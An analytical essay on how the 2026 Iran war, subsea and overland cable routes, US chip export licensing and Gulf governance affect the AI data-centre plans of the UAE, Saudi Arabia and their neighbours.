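More cables would make each break less serious, but the war has stopped companies from laying them. Meta's 2Africa cable has stalled in both the Red Sea and the Gulf. The Red Sea section was already on hold because of the Houthis. The Gulf section, called Pearls, was due to connect the Gulf states, Pakistan and India in 2026. In March the contractor, Alcatel Submarine Networks, declared force majeure, a legal notice that events beyond its control prevented it from doing the work, according to MEA Tech Watch's *2Africa Pearls deployment on hold as ASN cites force majeure* (2026). TechSpot reports that much of the cable was already on the floor of the Gulf, but the contractor had yet to connect it to stations on shore, and its ship was stuck in a Saudi port.

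The owners of SeaMeWe-6, a cable between South-East Asia and Europe, hoped to avoid the conflict in the Red Sea by routing it through the Gulf to Bahrain and then overland across Saudi Arabia, but the Gulf is also a conflict zone.

Ooredoo is spending more than $500 million on Fibre in the Gulf, a cable system of almost 2,000 km that it plans to finish in late 2027. In August, Fakhroo told Hancock that cable-laying ships could not get inside the strait and that work in Iraq was partly on hold. Meanwhile, the company was surveying the seabed elsewhere and building the sections on land.

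### Going overland

Land cables avoid the straits, and crews can repair them from a truck. A fairly direct line from Dubai through Iraq and Turkey to Frankfurt might also be 3,000 km shorter than the sea route, cutting latency by about 30 ms. Alexander mentions two such projects announced in February 2026.

SilkLink is an $800 million, 4,500 km fibre network in Syria, with a landing station for undersea cables at Tartus on the Mediterranean and links to Jordan, Lebanon and Turkey. The Saudi telecoms group stc owns 75% and Syria's sovereign fund owns the other 25%, according to Zawya. Traffic from the Gulf could cross Saudi Arabia and Jordan and reach Europe without passing through Hormuz, the Red Sea or Egypt. The first phase was due to start between August 2027 and February 2028, 18 to 24 months after the announcement.

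SilkLink is still mostly at the planning stage. In November the Syrian government was discussing it with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency (Al Fawaz, 2026, *La Syrie et l'UIT examinent le projet Silk Link*). The onward connections are further along. Syria and Cyprus have signed an agreement for a 240 km cable from Tartus, due in early 2028, and surveys of the route are under way (Telecompaper, *Unifi, Syrian Telecom and Cyta sign Ugarit 2 submarine cable deal*). In September they agreed on a second cable, Ebla (Jeles, 2026, *Syria, Cyprus sign agreement to establish Ebla submarine cable*). But cables from Tartus are also at risk. When one to Egypt failed and disrupted internet service across Syria, the state telecoms company blamed sabotage (Telecompaper, *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption*).

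WorldLink, a $700 million cable project by an Iraqi-UAE consortium, looks more exposed. It would run under the Gulf from the UAE to Iraq's Faw Peninsula, which is beside the Iranian border, and then overland through Iraq and Kurdistan to Turkey. The undersea part needs the same kind of ship that currently cannot reach Ooredoo's cable. The consortium planned to build WorldLink in phases over five years. In May, S&P Global (2026) warned that the war and the closure of Hormuz might delay it.

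A third project, which Alexander leaves out, may be finished sooner. Ooredoo and stc are building a 1,931 km line from Jeddah on the Red Sea through Riyadh to Oman. They announced it in February 2025 and allowed 24 months, so it is due in early 2027. It would let Gulf traffic reach the open ocean without passing through either strait, and it crosses only two countries, both with working governments and an interest in finishing it. It would strengthen Saudi Arabia's position more than the UAE's, since it connects Riyadh's data centres to both coasts. If the Houthis' campaign cut the cables near Yemen, Riyadh could still reach Asia through Oman and Europe through the northern Red Sea.

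## Chips and relations with the United States and China

A data centre needs chips to run AI, however cheap its power or fast its cables, and the US government decides who may buy the best ones. Alexander puts international relationships last among his seven enablers, but losing this one can make the others useless, because neither money nor gas can produce a substitute for the chips. He calls access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, the most significant constraint on AI worldwide in recent years. Nvidia, which has a near-monopoly on GPUs, sold more than $200 billion worth in 2025.

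Nvidia designs its GPUs in the United States, and factories in Taiwan make them. The US government claims the right to control chips that depend on American technology, wherever they are made or sold. It has limited exports partly to leave enough for American companies and partly to keep the chips away from China. The main Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend series. The US government has also tried to limit the use of Ascend chips abroad, claiming that Huawei illegally used American technology to develop them.

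The 11.6 GW of data centres that Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia have announced would need almost six million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each chip needs about 2 kW, including its share of the servers and cooling, so a gigawatt can run about 500,000 of them. The owners would have to replace the chips every few years, so a single US export licence, however generous, would not end the Gulf's dependence on Washington.

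### The break with Chinese suppliers and the first licences

American doubts centred on Abu Dhabi's G42, which had bought Chinese hardware and owned shares in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In late 2023 G42 decided to cut these ties. It removed Huawei's equipment from its data centres and sold its Chinese holdings, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. Alexander thinks G42 acted largely because American companies had a clear technological lead. Elizabeth Dent, in The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America’s Next AI Security Test*, writes that G42 renounced its Chinese links after the Biden administration declared it a security risk. Both explanations can be true, since American pressure would have had little effect if Chinese chips had been just as good.

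The break did not immediately get G42 the chips it wanted. The Biden administration seems to have allowed only mid-range ones, for Microsoft's data centres in the UAE, while it worked on a global rule. US officials also reviewed the American chipmaker Cerebras because G42 placed most of its orders, and Cerebras had to postpone its stock market listing. The officials cleared Cerebras in March 2025.

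The worldwide AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Alexander writes that the administration rescinded it, but according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the formal repeal came only in November 2026. For the 18 months between the announcement and the repeal, exporters could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied.

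In the month he dropped the rule, President Trump visited the Gulf and agreed to let Saudi Arabia and the UAE buy advanced chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) sets out the terms for the Abu Dhabi campus. G42 would build the campus and operate it in partnership with American companies. Only American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers could use the computing capacity, and the two governments would tighten checks on customers. Alexander describes a stricter condition, that American companies must operate the data centres where the chips are used.

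In return, the Gulf states promised to buy large quantities of chips and to invest in the United States. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* puts the commitments of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE to US-linked technology at roughly $2.5 trillion. All the Gulf funds' deals are forecast to total $136 billion this year. At that rate, meeting the commitments would take about 18 years, so the pledges are much less certain than the supply of chips.

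The chips also took a while, and the Commerce Department did not grant the first Blackwell licences, to G42 and HUMAIN, until November 2025. G42's licence covered tens of thousands of chips, according to The Edge Singapore. If it covered 50,000, they would need about 100 MW, half the campus's planned opening capacity. G42 agreed to run the chips under a security system that follows US guidelines, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, promised that the company would match in America whatever it built at home, according to a company statement in AI Spectrum India's *G42 receives U.S. approval for advanced AI chip exports*.

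HUMAIN's chief executive posted photographs of the first chips to reach Saudi Arabia in January 2026. Luma AI, an American company in which HUMAIN is a major investor, said it would move some of its inference to Saudi Arabia. CSIS reports that Nvidia is to supply HUMAIN with up to 600,000 GPUs. These would use about 1.2 GW, less than a fifth of the Saudi target. Dent wrote in November that the most advanced chips were arriving in the Gulf, but did not say how many.

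### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

On 10 July, the day Trump declared the ceasefire with Iran over, the United States made it much easier to export chips to the UAE. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, published the details in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the approved American companies include Amazon, Apple and xAI.

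| Buyer | Licence for advanced chips | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Not needed | Does not cover state-owned companies |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Not needed | They must become US companies by April 2027 or seek approval again |
| Listed American AI companies and their subsidiaries in the UAE | Not needed | The general limits on end uses apply |
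| MGX | Needed | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies in the UAE | Needed | They can apply to join the list |
| Buyers in the other five Gulf states | Needed | The July rule does not cover them |

The rule loosened the terms of 2025, when G42 needed a licence for each purchase. But Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* disputes press reports that licensing had ended, because BIS still approves every recipient by name. Washington can therefore remove a recipient from the list. The rule also lets the UAE's armed forces acquire AI chips freely, which may make it harder for the country to persuade Iran that its data centres are civilian.

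The introduction to the rule gives G42's deadline for becoming an American company as 6 April, but the list of approved companies gives it as 10 April, according to *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026). The introduction doesn't explain how the two companies are to become American. A brother of Abu Dhabi's ruler founded G42, the UAE's national AI company, and the emirate built its AI plans around it. If G42 meets the deadline, it will be subject to American law in a way that it isn't now.

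In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that it is unclear what the United States got in return for the rule. BIS gave several reasons for it, including trade, the UAE's investments in America and its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Most of these were old, and the UAE had already given its help in the war. The rule therefore looks more like a reward than an exchange, with G42's change of nationality as the only large new demand.

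### The Trump family's cryptocurrency firm

An investment in a Trump family business may also explain the UAE's success. In January 2025 a company linked to G42 bought a $500 million stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency firm whose majority owner was the Trump family. Alexander notes that the purchase became public only in February 2026. Between those dates, the administration approved the Abu Dhabi campus and G42's first Blackwell chips.

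MGX also did business with World Liberty, using the firm's stablecoin, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in 2025. USD1 is a digital token meant to keep the value of one dollar. A stablecoin's issuer takes in real dollars and can earn interest on them until the holders cash out. At 4% a year, $2 billion would earn $80 million. After BIS promised in July to look favourably on applications involving MGX, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify about the rule, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report.

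Both governments deny that these deals influenced the licences. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show that anyone traded chips for money. HUMAIN got its first Blackwell licence in the same month as G42, and Alexander mentions no Saudi stake in World Liberty. The UAE had also spent two years distancing itself from China before the first licences, and it helped the United States in a war before the July rule.

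Even if the denials are true, the connection is a risk for the UAE. Alexander observes that it has made chip exports more partisan. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the campus will need new chips long after that. A later administration could easily take G42 off the list, especially if voters saw the list as a favour to Trump's business partners.

### How China could get the chips, or just use them

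China hawks in both American parties worry that someone could ship the chips on to China, or that a Chinese company could rent time on them without moving them. Large shipments are hard to hide, because inspectors can visit a data centre and count its servers. Renting leaves nothing for customs officers to find, because the customer sends its data over the internet, trains a model on the chips and downloads the result.

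Renting out access to American chips became a political scandal in November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on the 12th, after reports of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to the chips. AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) reported that the former executive was suspected of being a Chinese government agent, but that details of the relationship were unclear. Megaspeed said it took its duty to comply with US export law "extremely seriously".

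Four days after the resignation, the Commerce Department published a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect on 19 November. In *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, McQue (2026) describes the rule as closing a loophole that let Chinese companies use chips they could not buy. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that the data centre will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Data centres already providing such computing have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

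The rule measures computing in units of total processing performance, which multiply a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. The limit is 12 million units for a data centre or a group of linked ones. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 36,000 units. The limit is therefore

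12,000,000 / 36,000 ≈ 333 chips.

The 333 chips allowed under the new limit would use less than 1 MW, a tiny fraction of a 5 GW campus, so Gulf operators cannot take on large Chinese customers without American permission. But that many chips can still do useful work. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in late 2024, on 2,048 older Nvidia chips in about two months. Those chips had 2.7 times as much computing power as the new limit allows, so a customer just under the limit could repeat the training in about five months.

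G42's special status doesn't exempt it from this rule. The July exemption explicitly leaves in force the restrictions in part 744 of the export regulations, which cover who buys the chips and how they use them, and the new rule is section 744.24. The rule weakens Alexander's claim that the Gulf states benefit from good ties with both sides. They can still trade with China and invest there, but they can sell it very little of the computing capacity they are spending so much to build.

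Dent thinks significant loopholes remain. China could gain access through contractors, cloud customers or equipment connected to American systems, with or without the Gulf partner's knowledge. She wants independent checks of G42's ownership, partners and operations because diplomatic assurances are not enough. She also worries about Saudi Arabia because it still works with both American and Chinese technology companies. She gives no example of a leak from the Gulf, but the Megaspeed affair makes her argument more persuasive because the company was based in Singapore, another close partner of the United States.

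Alexander compares chips with the mobile networks of the late 2010s. Washington warned at the time that China could use equipment from Huawei and ZTE to spy on countries with US bases. Several Gulf states used the equipment for their 5G networks even after the United States made the issue a condition for selling F-35 fighters to the UAE. Chinese 5G equipment was cheaper than its rivals and about as good. In AI, the American product was clearly better, and G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers to get it.

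The comparison suggests that the Gulf states will side with Washington on AI as long as American chips stay well ahead of Huawei's. If Huawei caught up, they would have much less reason to accept American conditions. Alexander also raises the possibility that China might invade or blockade Taiwan, which makes almost all AI chips, and then use access to chips to demand political concessions from the Gulf.

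For now, the November rule may even help the UAE. It adds licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, although qualifying American companies there are exempt. A local company in Singapore now needs a licence for chips that G42 can buy without one. In *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, Essaid (2026) likewise argues that the uncertainty could give Gulf technology companies an edge. In *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, Hancock (2026) is more worried, because the region has bet so heavily on Nvidia. A new chief executive at Nvidia matters less to the Gulf than a change in the licensing rules, but Huang's resignation has made Congress likely to examine both more closely.

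### Did siding with Washington attract the attacks?

The Gulf governments had strongly advised the United States against attacking Iran. The United States attacked anyway, and kept escalating after it was clear that Iran's main strategy was to hurt the Gulf states. Alexander reported that this caused real frustration. Khalaf Al Habtoor, a Dubai property billionaire, complained bluntly in an open letter to Trump, and a former US envoy on Iran warned that the Gulf states might turn further towards China and Russia. Alexander still did not expect a break sharp enough to affect AI. He thought the United States might have to work to keep its partners, perhaps by making chips easier to export.

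In an analysis for CSIS, Joseph Farsakh asks whether alignment with the United States caused the danger it was meant to prevent. Farsakh argues that the UAE went furthest in aligning itself, by signing the Abraham Accords with Israel in 2020 and working closely with Israeli intelligence. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait kept more distance, and Iran attacked them less fiercely. According to Farsakh, advisers in Gulf royal courts are now asking whether the alliance "paint[ed] a target" on their countries.

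The pattern is real, but it has other explanations. The UAE is close to Iran and has more of the ports, towers and foreign businesses whose loss would alarm investors. The attacks on AWS don't settle the question, because its two Gulf regions were in the UAE and Bahrain, the two Gulf states that signed the Accords. Keeping some distance from Israel did not protect the other Gulf states very well, since the war has hit the economies of Kuwait and Qatar hardest. Still, Iran named the American use of Gulf cloud services as a reason for its attacks, so Farsakh is probably right that the partnership added to the danger.

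The advisers' governments moved closer to Washington, regardless of what the advisers were asking. By Farsakh's account, the UAE had the most reason to regret the alliance, but it helped the US campaign and got the chip rule that Alexander had partly predicted. In November, Qatar and the UAE joined Israel in an American AI pact, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). Qatar's signature is more surprising than the UAE's, because Farsakh presents Qatar as a model of an independent foreign policy and Israel had bombed Doha only 14 months earlier.

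The Gulf states show little sign of turning to other partners. Abu Dhabi's largest fund invested in the Chinese AI company MiniMax in January 2026, and MGX is helping to build a 1.4 GW campus in France with the French AI company Mistral, but both deals came before the war. Nvidia is also a partner in the French project, so the project does not end the UAE's reliance on American chips. Saudi Arabia still works with Chinese companies, as it did before the war.

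This supports Alexander but doesn't contradict Farsakh, who also thought a dramatic break unlikely and expected Gulf technology investment to stay where it was. Farsakh predicts that the Gulf states will seek more political and security independence, which would affect decisions about bases and wars sooner than chip orders. As long as nobody else sells comparable chips, a Gulf ruler who has lost faith in American protection still has to buy them from the United States.

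### Selling AI to poorer countries

The Gulf states hope to serve other countries as well as themselves. According to the Commerce Department, nearly half the world's people live within 3,200 km of the UAE. Alexander argues that Gulf companies have the money, contacts and political neutrality to be trusted partners in Africa and Asia. Daniel Benaim, a former US diplomat, thinks they can open markets where American technology companies rarely go alone.

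One product is the data embassy, a store of government data that is held in another country but remains under the owner's laws. Estonia set up the first in Luxembourg so that the state could keep working if an attack destroyed its computers at home. G42 launched its version in January 2026, offering governments storage and computing under their own legal authority. G42 presents it partly as a stopgap for countries that have not yet built their own data centres. HUMAIN has a similar offer.

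A data embassy should be somewhere safer than the customer's own country, and the war has made it difficult to claim that Abu Dhabi is. Keeping a second copy elsewhere would reduce the risk, but the customer might then doubt that it needs the one in Abu Dhabi. G42's promise of legal control would also be harder to keep if G42 became an American company, because US law can require American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. Governments that chose Abu Dhabi for its neutrality might object to that exposure.

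Language models are less exposed to the war, because their owners can keep copies anywhere. Saudi Arabia has developed ALLaM and Qatar has developed Fanar, both for Arabic. G42's NANDA is for Hindi, the language of one of the UAE's largest migrant communities. Alexander sees a market in languages that the big AI companies have neglected. But the leading American models now handle Arabic and Hindi well, so a specialised model has to offer something more, such as better performance on local dialects or law.

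The most ambitious foreign project, a 1 GW data centre in Kenya, was already in trouble before the war, and Alexander says it appears to be on hold. G42 and Microsoft announced it in May 2024, along with a Swahili model from G42. The data centre would run on geothermal power from the Rift Valley and use the equivalent of about 40% of Kenya's peak electricity demand, which is roughly 2.4 GW.

Smaller projects look more realistic. In February 2026 G42 and Cerebras announced a supercomputer in India with a capacity of 8 exaflops, or 8 billion billion calculations a second. Reaching that capacity would take about 64 of Cerebras's current machines, which together draw roughly 1.5 MW. G42 has also signed an agreement to develop data centres in Vietnam with two local partners. Like the Gulf funds' other foreign investments, these projects are out of range of Iranian drones but add no computing capacity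 in the Gulf.

### Qatar's helium

The chip industry also depends on the Gulf. Qatar separates helium from natural gas and supplies about a third of the world's total, which chipmakers use to cool silicon wafers during production. Alexander reports that the war was causing shortages that might affect factories in Taiwan. If helium output falls in proportion, the damage to a fifth of Qatar's LNG capacity removes about 7% of the world's helium supply until the repairs are finished. Closing the Strait of Hormuz blocks most of the rest of Qatar's helium, and producers cannot store it indefinitely until the strait reopens because liquid helium slowly boils away in its containers.

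The dependence on Qatari helium gives Washington another reason to want peace in the Gulf, but Qatar would find it hard to use as leverage. Withholding helium would deprive Qatar of income it badly needs, and chipmakers could outbid most other buyers for the remaining supply, since helium is a very small part of the cost of a chip. A serious shortage would also delay the chips that Qatar and its neighbours have ordered.

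## Government decisions and investors' confidence

Two of Alexander's enablers, leadership and the business environment, affect whether planned projects get built. Gulf rulers can have a campus built, but they can't force foreign companies to occupy it, and those companies have to trust the place enough to stay for years.

### Decisions by a few people

Alexander argues that the Gulf's centralised monarchies can take bold decisions quickly and see them through. Oil has given them practice, because falling prices force governments to cut spending at short notice, and finite reserves force them to plan for leaner times. He considers leadership the most basic enabler, without which the others would not have made the region so prominent in AI.

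His main evidence is that the Gulf states started on AI years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. In 2017 the UAE published a national AI strategy and made Omar bin Sultan Al Olama the world's first minister for AI, which some people mocked as premature. Qatar launched an AI centre soon afterwards. In 2019 Saudi Arabia set up a government authority for data and AI, and Abu Dhabi founded a graduate university for AI.

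The UAE's early AI strategy is weak evidence by itself, since Canada and China published theirs first. The investment that followed is more unusual. When AI became too expensive for G42 to fund alone, it joined the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala in creating MGX, which aims to build a $100 billion portfolio. HUMAIN followed in May 2025 and Qai in December 2025.

Kuwait is about as rich but started late, which Alexander attributes partly to its leaders paying less attention to AI. But Kuwait also had the Gulf's strongest elected parliament, which often obstructed the government until the emir suspended it in May 2024, so its leaders' lack of control may have mattered as much as their lack of interest. Oman's rulers face far less opposition, but Oman has less money and only a modest AI programme, which suggests that leadership matters most where there is already money to spend.

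Very few people make the decisions in Abu Dhabi. The Straits Times reports that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, also controls G42. When the war made the AI campus a security problem, he already controlled the company building it. That should make it easy to change plans. It also meant that the public learned about the changes from anonymous sources, about six months after officials began their review.

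### Saudi Arabia's changes of plan

Alexander concedes that relying on a few officials and royals can waste capital on unproductive projects and lead to sudden reversals. He thinks the speed of their decisions has been worth it in AI. He gives no examples of such waste or reversals, but there is a striking one in Saudi Arabia.

The Line was to be a 170 km long city for nine million people, built as two parallel rows of skyscrapers. It is part of NEOM, the development in the north-west that also includes Oxagon. The government originally wanted 1.5 million residents by 2030, but in April 2024 Bloomberg reported that officials expected fewer than 300,000 by then, with only 2.4 km of the city built. In January 2026 the Financial Times reported that NEOM would become much smaller and might turn into a data-centre hub. NEOM belongs to PIF, whose recent write-downs nearly equal Stargate UAE's whole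 budget.

AI may gain from this reversal, as it did when Masdar decided to sell its solar power to data centres instead of making hydrogen. But the same few people could cut the AI programme just as abruptly. If the Saudi target of 6.6 GW shrank by 80%, as the 2030 population target for The Line did, the kingdom would have 1.3 GW. That is more than the whole Gulf had at the end of 2024, but less than 1% of the capacity McKinsey expects worldwide in 2030.

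Data centres are easier to scale back than a city. HUMAIN is starting with 250 MW, which can earn money while the company decides whether to build more, whereas two kilometres of a 170 km city would be much less useful. HUMAIN's partners still risk misjudging how much computing the government will want in a few years. The company has announced 1 GW with Cisco and AMD by 2030, 500 MW with xAI and up to 1 GW with Saudi Telecom. If none of these overlap, they make up as much as 38% of the Saudi target.

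### Influence without elections

Some critics object to the Gulf's influence over AI because so few people would decide how to use it. CSIS warns that countries could use chips meant for civilian purposes to start military programmes or strengthen authoritarian rule.

Alexander suggests that this concern explains why Anthropic was at first reluctant to take Gulf money. He points out that the company has also clashed with the US Department of War by refusing to let it use the AI model Claude for autonomous killing or mass surveillance. He therefore sees the concern as part of a wider debate about how companies and governments of all types might misuse AI, and about superintelligent systems acting dangerously on their own. He adds that Washington considers Gulf AI largely benign, provided nothing leaks to China.

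Democracies can misuse AI too, but Anthropic was able to fight the Pentagon in court, while a company in Abu Dhabi would have little hope of winning a case against the ruling family over surveillance. Washington's view of Gulf AI doesn't settle the matter either, because it concerns American interests, not the people who live under these governments and cannot vote them out.

### Six governments, six plans

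The Gulf states discuss digital policy in bodies such as the GCC e-Government Committee, but Alexander saw no sign of a joint AI project. The states compete for the same companies. Since 2024 Saudi Arabia has generally refused government contracts to foreign firms whose regional headquarters are outside the kingdom, a rule that mainly threatens Dubai.

Political relations between Gulf states are also unstable. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain cut ties with Qatar in 2017 and did not restore them until 2021. *Middle East conflict* (Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia and Qatar signed a defence pact in early December 2026. A government might reasonably hesitate to store its data in a neighbouring country when relations can change that much in a few years.

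Rivalry among the Gulf states lets companies bargain for better terms, and they don't have to choose sides. Cisco, for example, is a partner in both HUMAIN's plans and the Abu Dhabi campus. A bad decision by one ruler also doesn't stop the other five from building.

In *From Crude to Compute*, Mohammed Soliman (2025) proposes that the six Gulf states eventually combine their efforts in a "GCC AI stack", a shared system that includes everything AI needs, from chips and electricity to data centres and software. Each government would first build its own capacity as fast as it could. The six would then link their data centres into a network that shares computing, expand the regional electricity grid and harmonise their rules. Soliman prefers this order because waiting for everyone to agree would paralyse them, while never joining up would leave them as fragmented as Europe.

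He thinks the Gulf could install 5–10% of the world's new AI chips over the next decade. That share of the 112 GW of growth that McKinsey expects by 2030 would be about 6–11 GW, close to the 11.6 GW that Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia have announced. The estimate therefore depends on their building much of what they have promised. The policy arm of General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm that invests in AI, supported the work.

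A better regional grid would make it easier to power the planned data centers. Soliman reports that the six states generated 756 TWh of electricity in 2023, an average of 86 GW. The announced 11.6 GW would be about 13% of that average, whereas the Abu Dhabi campus alone equals a quarter of the UAE's demand. But sharing electricity would help least in August, when all six states need their power plants for air conditioning.

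The war has strengthened the case for common rules on data. In the early 2020s, Gulf states passed laws that kept sensitive public-sector data within their borders. After the March attacks, cloud companies advised customers to move their work elsewhere, but governments found that they legally could not, according to Responsible Statecraft. Under common rules, a Kuwaiti ministry might keep a backup in western Saudi Arabia. But Iran attacked all six Gulf states on the first day of the war, so a regional network would still need copies farther away.

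### What business rankings measure

For most of the 20th century, foreigners could own only minority stakes in Gulf businesses. Dubai began to change this in its free zones in the 1980s, and foreigners can now own companies outright in many sectors across the region. Alexander also cites low taxes, few trade barriers, less bureaucracy and stronger legal protection.

His broadest evidence is the 2025 World Competitiveness Ranking of 69 economies by IMD, a Swiss business school. The table shows this ranking alongside his estimates of where the Gulf's data centre capacity is located.

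| Country | IMD rank, 2025 | Share of Gulf data centre capacity, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5th | About 40% |
| Qatar | 9th | About 10% |
| Saudi Arabia | 17th | About 40% |
| Bahrain | 22nd | Small |
| Oman | 28th | Small |
| Kuwait | 36th | Small |

IMD combines economic statistics with a survey of executives, so a high rank is decent evidence that companies can operate in a country without much trouble. The three highest-ranked Gulf states are also the three with large AI programmes. But the ranking is a poor guide to success in AI. The United States came 13th and China 16th, both behind Qatar, and Saudi Arabia has about four times Qatar's capacity despite ranking lower. The 2025 ranking also predates the war, which began in February 2026.

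Low taxes are also a weaker attraction for the biggest companies than they seem. The UAE taxes most company profits at 9%, but since 2025 it has charged large multinationals at least 15%. Saudi Arabia's standard rate for foreign companies is 20%, almost the same as the American federal rate of 21%.

Alexander acknowledges that ownership remains highly concentrated. In the UAE, most data centres belong to Khazna, which is owned by G42 and MGX. A foreign operator can set up there fairly easily, but its main competitor is backed by the state. This may suit companies that want to rent from Khazna or partner with it better than those that want to compete with it.

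The last business advantage is data. In the United States, useful data is scattered across many organisations, and strict privacy laws limit how they can combine it. Gulf governments have data protection rules too, but their ministries can share information more freely, and perhaps give private partners access. Abu Dhabi has used this to put nearly a thousand government services into one AI-powered app, TAMM. Such sharing helps a government build AI services for its own residents, but does less to attract foreign customers, who may worry about who else can see their data. The laws that trapped public data in March also show that the rules are flexible only inside each country.

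### How the war might end

Alexander thinks the war has not weakened the Gulf leaders' commitment to AI. He thinks it may even have strengthened that commitment, because the blocked oil exports show the danger of relying on oil and because armies increasingly use AI. He is less sure about foreign investors, and expects their confidence to depend above all on how the war ends.

A credible agreement could quickly restore investors' confidence, as could broad acceptance that the war had done too much harm to repeat. Periodic bombing or an unstable Iran could damage that confidence for a long time.

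A credible agreement seemed closest in late June. On 22 June, five days after the two presidents signed their memorandum, negotiators in Switzerland agreed on a roadmap to a permanent settlement within 60 days, according to Arab News' *Vance says US-Iran talks lay ‘good foundation’ for final peace deal* (2026). Eighteen days later, Trump declared that the ceasefire was over. Hopes rose again on 6 November, when Arab News' *US and Iran edge closer to potential breakthrough in talks* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of progress. By early December, Trump had ruled out a deal, Borbon and colleagues reported.

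Overall, the year has most resembled repeated bombing. On 30 August the United States struck Iranian forces for the first time in more than a month, and Iran fired missiles at American forces in Jordan within hours. *Iran War Threatens the Economies of Trump's Gulf Allies* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that experts expected more such exchanges even without all-out war. Richard Fontaine, of the Center for a New American Security, wrote that both sides were "settling in for a long U.S.-Iran war."

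This is worse for investors in one respect than what Alexander described, because periodic raids would leave quiet intervals, while the American blockade and the Iranian attacks on ships have left few. But Iran's government survived the death of its supreme leader, so the internal collapse that Alexander also feared has not happened. ABC News' *Iran says war with US remains volatile* (2026) reported that leaders at the Doha Forum, a conference in Qatar, were still worried on 5 December about the lack of a clear way out of the war.

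Alexander also cites a more hopeful view from Sultan Al Qassemi, a leading Emirati intellectual, who notes that the UAE emerged stronger from the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid pandemic. But those crises hit almost every country, so investors had few better places to go, while this time they can go to Texas or Mumbai instead.

### What companies have done since the strikes

Companies have said very little about their plans in the region. At the end of March, Iran threatened the Middle Eastern sites of 17 American companies and G42. For Foreign Policy's *Will the Iran War Evaporate the Gulf’s AI Oasis?* (2026), Rishi Iyengar asked all of them and Amazon about their current and future investments there, and every one declined to comment or did not respond. When Reuters asked about the Abu Dhabi campus in September, OpenAI reported "good progress", SoftBank declined to comment, and Nvidia,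 Oracle and Cisco did not answer. Their silence doesn't show whether they plan to stay or leave, since either way they would not want to draw Iran's attention.

The reassuring statements are also inconclusive. Ten days into the war, the consultancy DGA Group predicted in *Momentum to invest in Gulf AI data centers* (2026) that most American and Gulf investors would find the risk manageable. Combs (2026) reports in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* that a speaker told a forum in June that major companies "aren't going to walk away".

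Oracle's expansion is the best evidence that American companies will stay. In late October it was opening more data centres in both the UAE and Saudi Arabia (Nagraj, 2026, *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*), even though it was on Iran's list and shrapnel had already hit one of its buildings in Dubai. Oracle probably committed to some of the new sites before the war, because data centres take a long time to plan and build, but it went ahead with them when it could have stopped.

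Oracle is wary of disclosing where the new sites are. Secrecy may delay their discovery, but it did not stop Iran from finding Stargate UAE's site.

Amazon has been slower to return. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the company has committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026, so a shortage of money does not explain why its Gulf regions are still disrupted. Damage, safety and access for repair crews may all play a part. Amazon's $5 billion partnership with HUMAIN is about 2% of that year's commitment, so the company could afford either to keep its Gulf plans without hurrying to carry them out or to drop them.

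Brookfield has confirmed that its $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar will go ahead. CSIS takes this as a sign that long-term investors are not pulling out, but also asks how a company's board can justify a ten-year commitment under threat from missiles and drones. The start of construction would be stronger evidence of Brookfield's commitment than its confirmation.

Gulf investors are hedging too. Al-Monitor's *'The Donald of Dubai'* (2026) reports that Hussain Sajwani, the chairman of Damac, is putting billions of dollars into data centres and hopes to lead the world in the field. But Damac has promised to invest at least $20 billion in data centres in the United States. The UAE government is still building at home, but it is reconsidering the single campus, which shows that it takes the danger seriously. Daniel Benaim, the former US diplomat, told Reuters that the war had been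 an "economic earthquake" for states that had long marketed themselves as safe havens.

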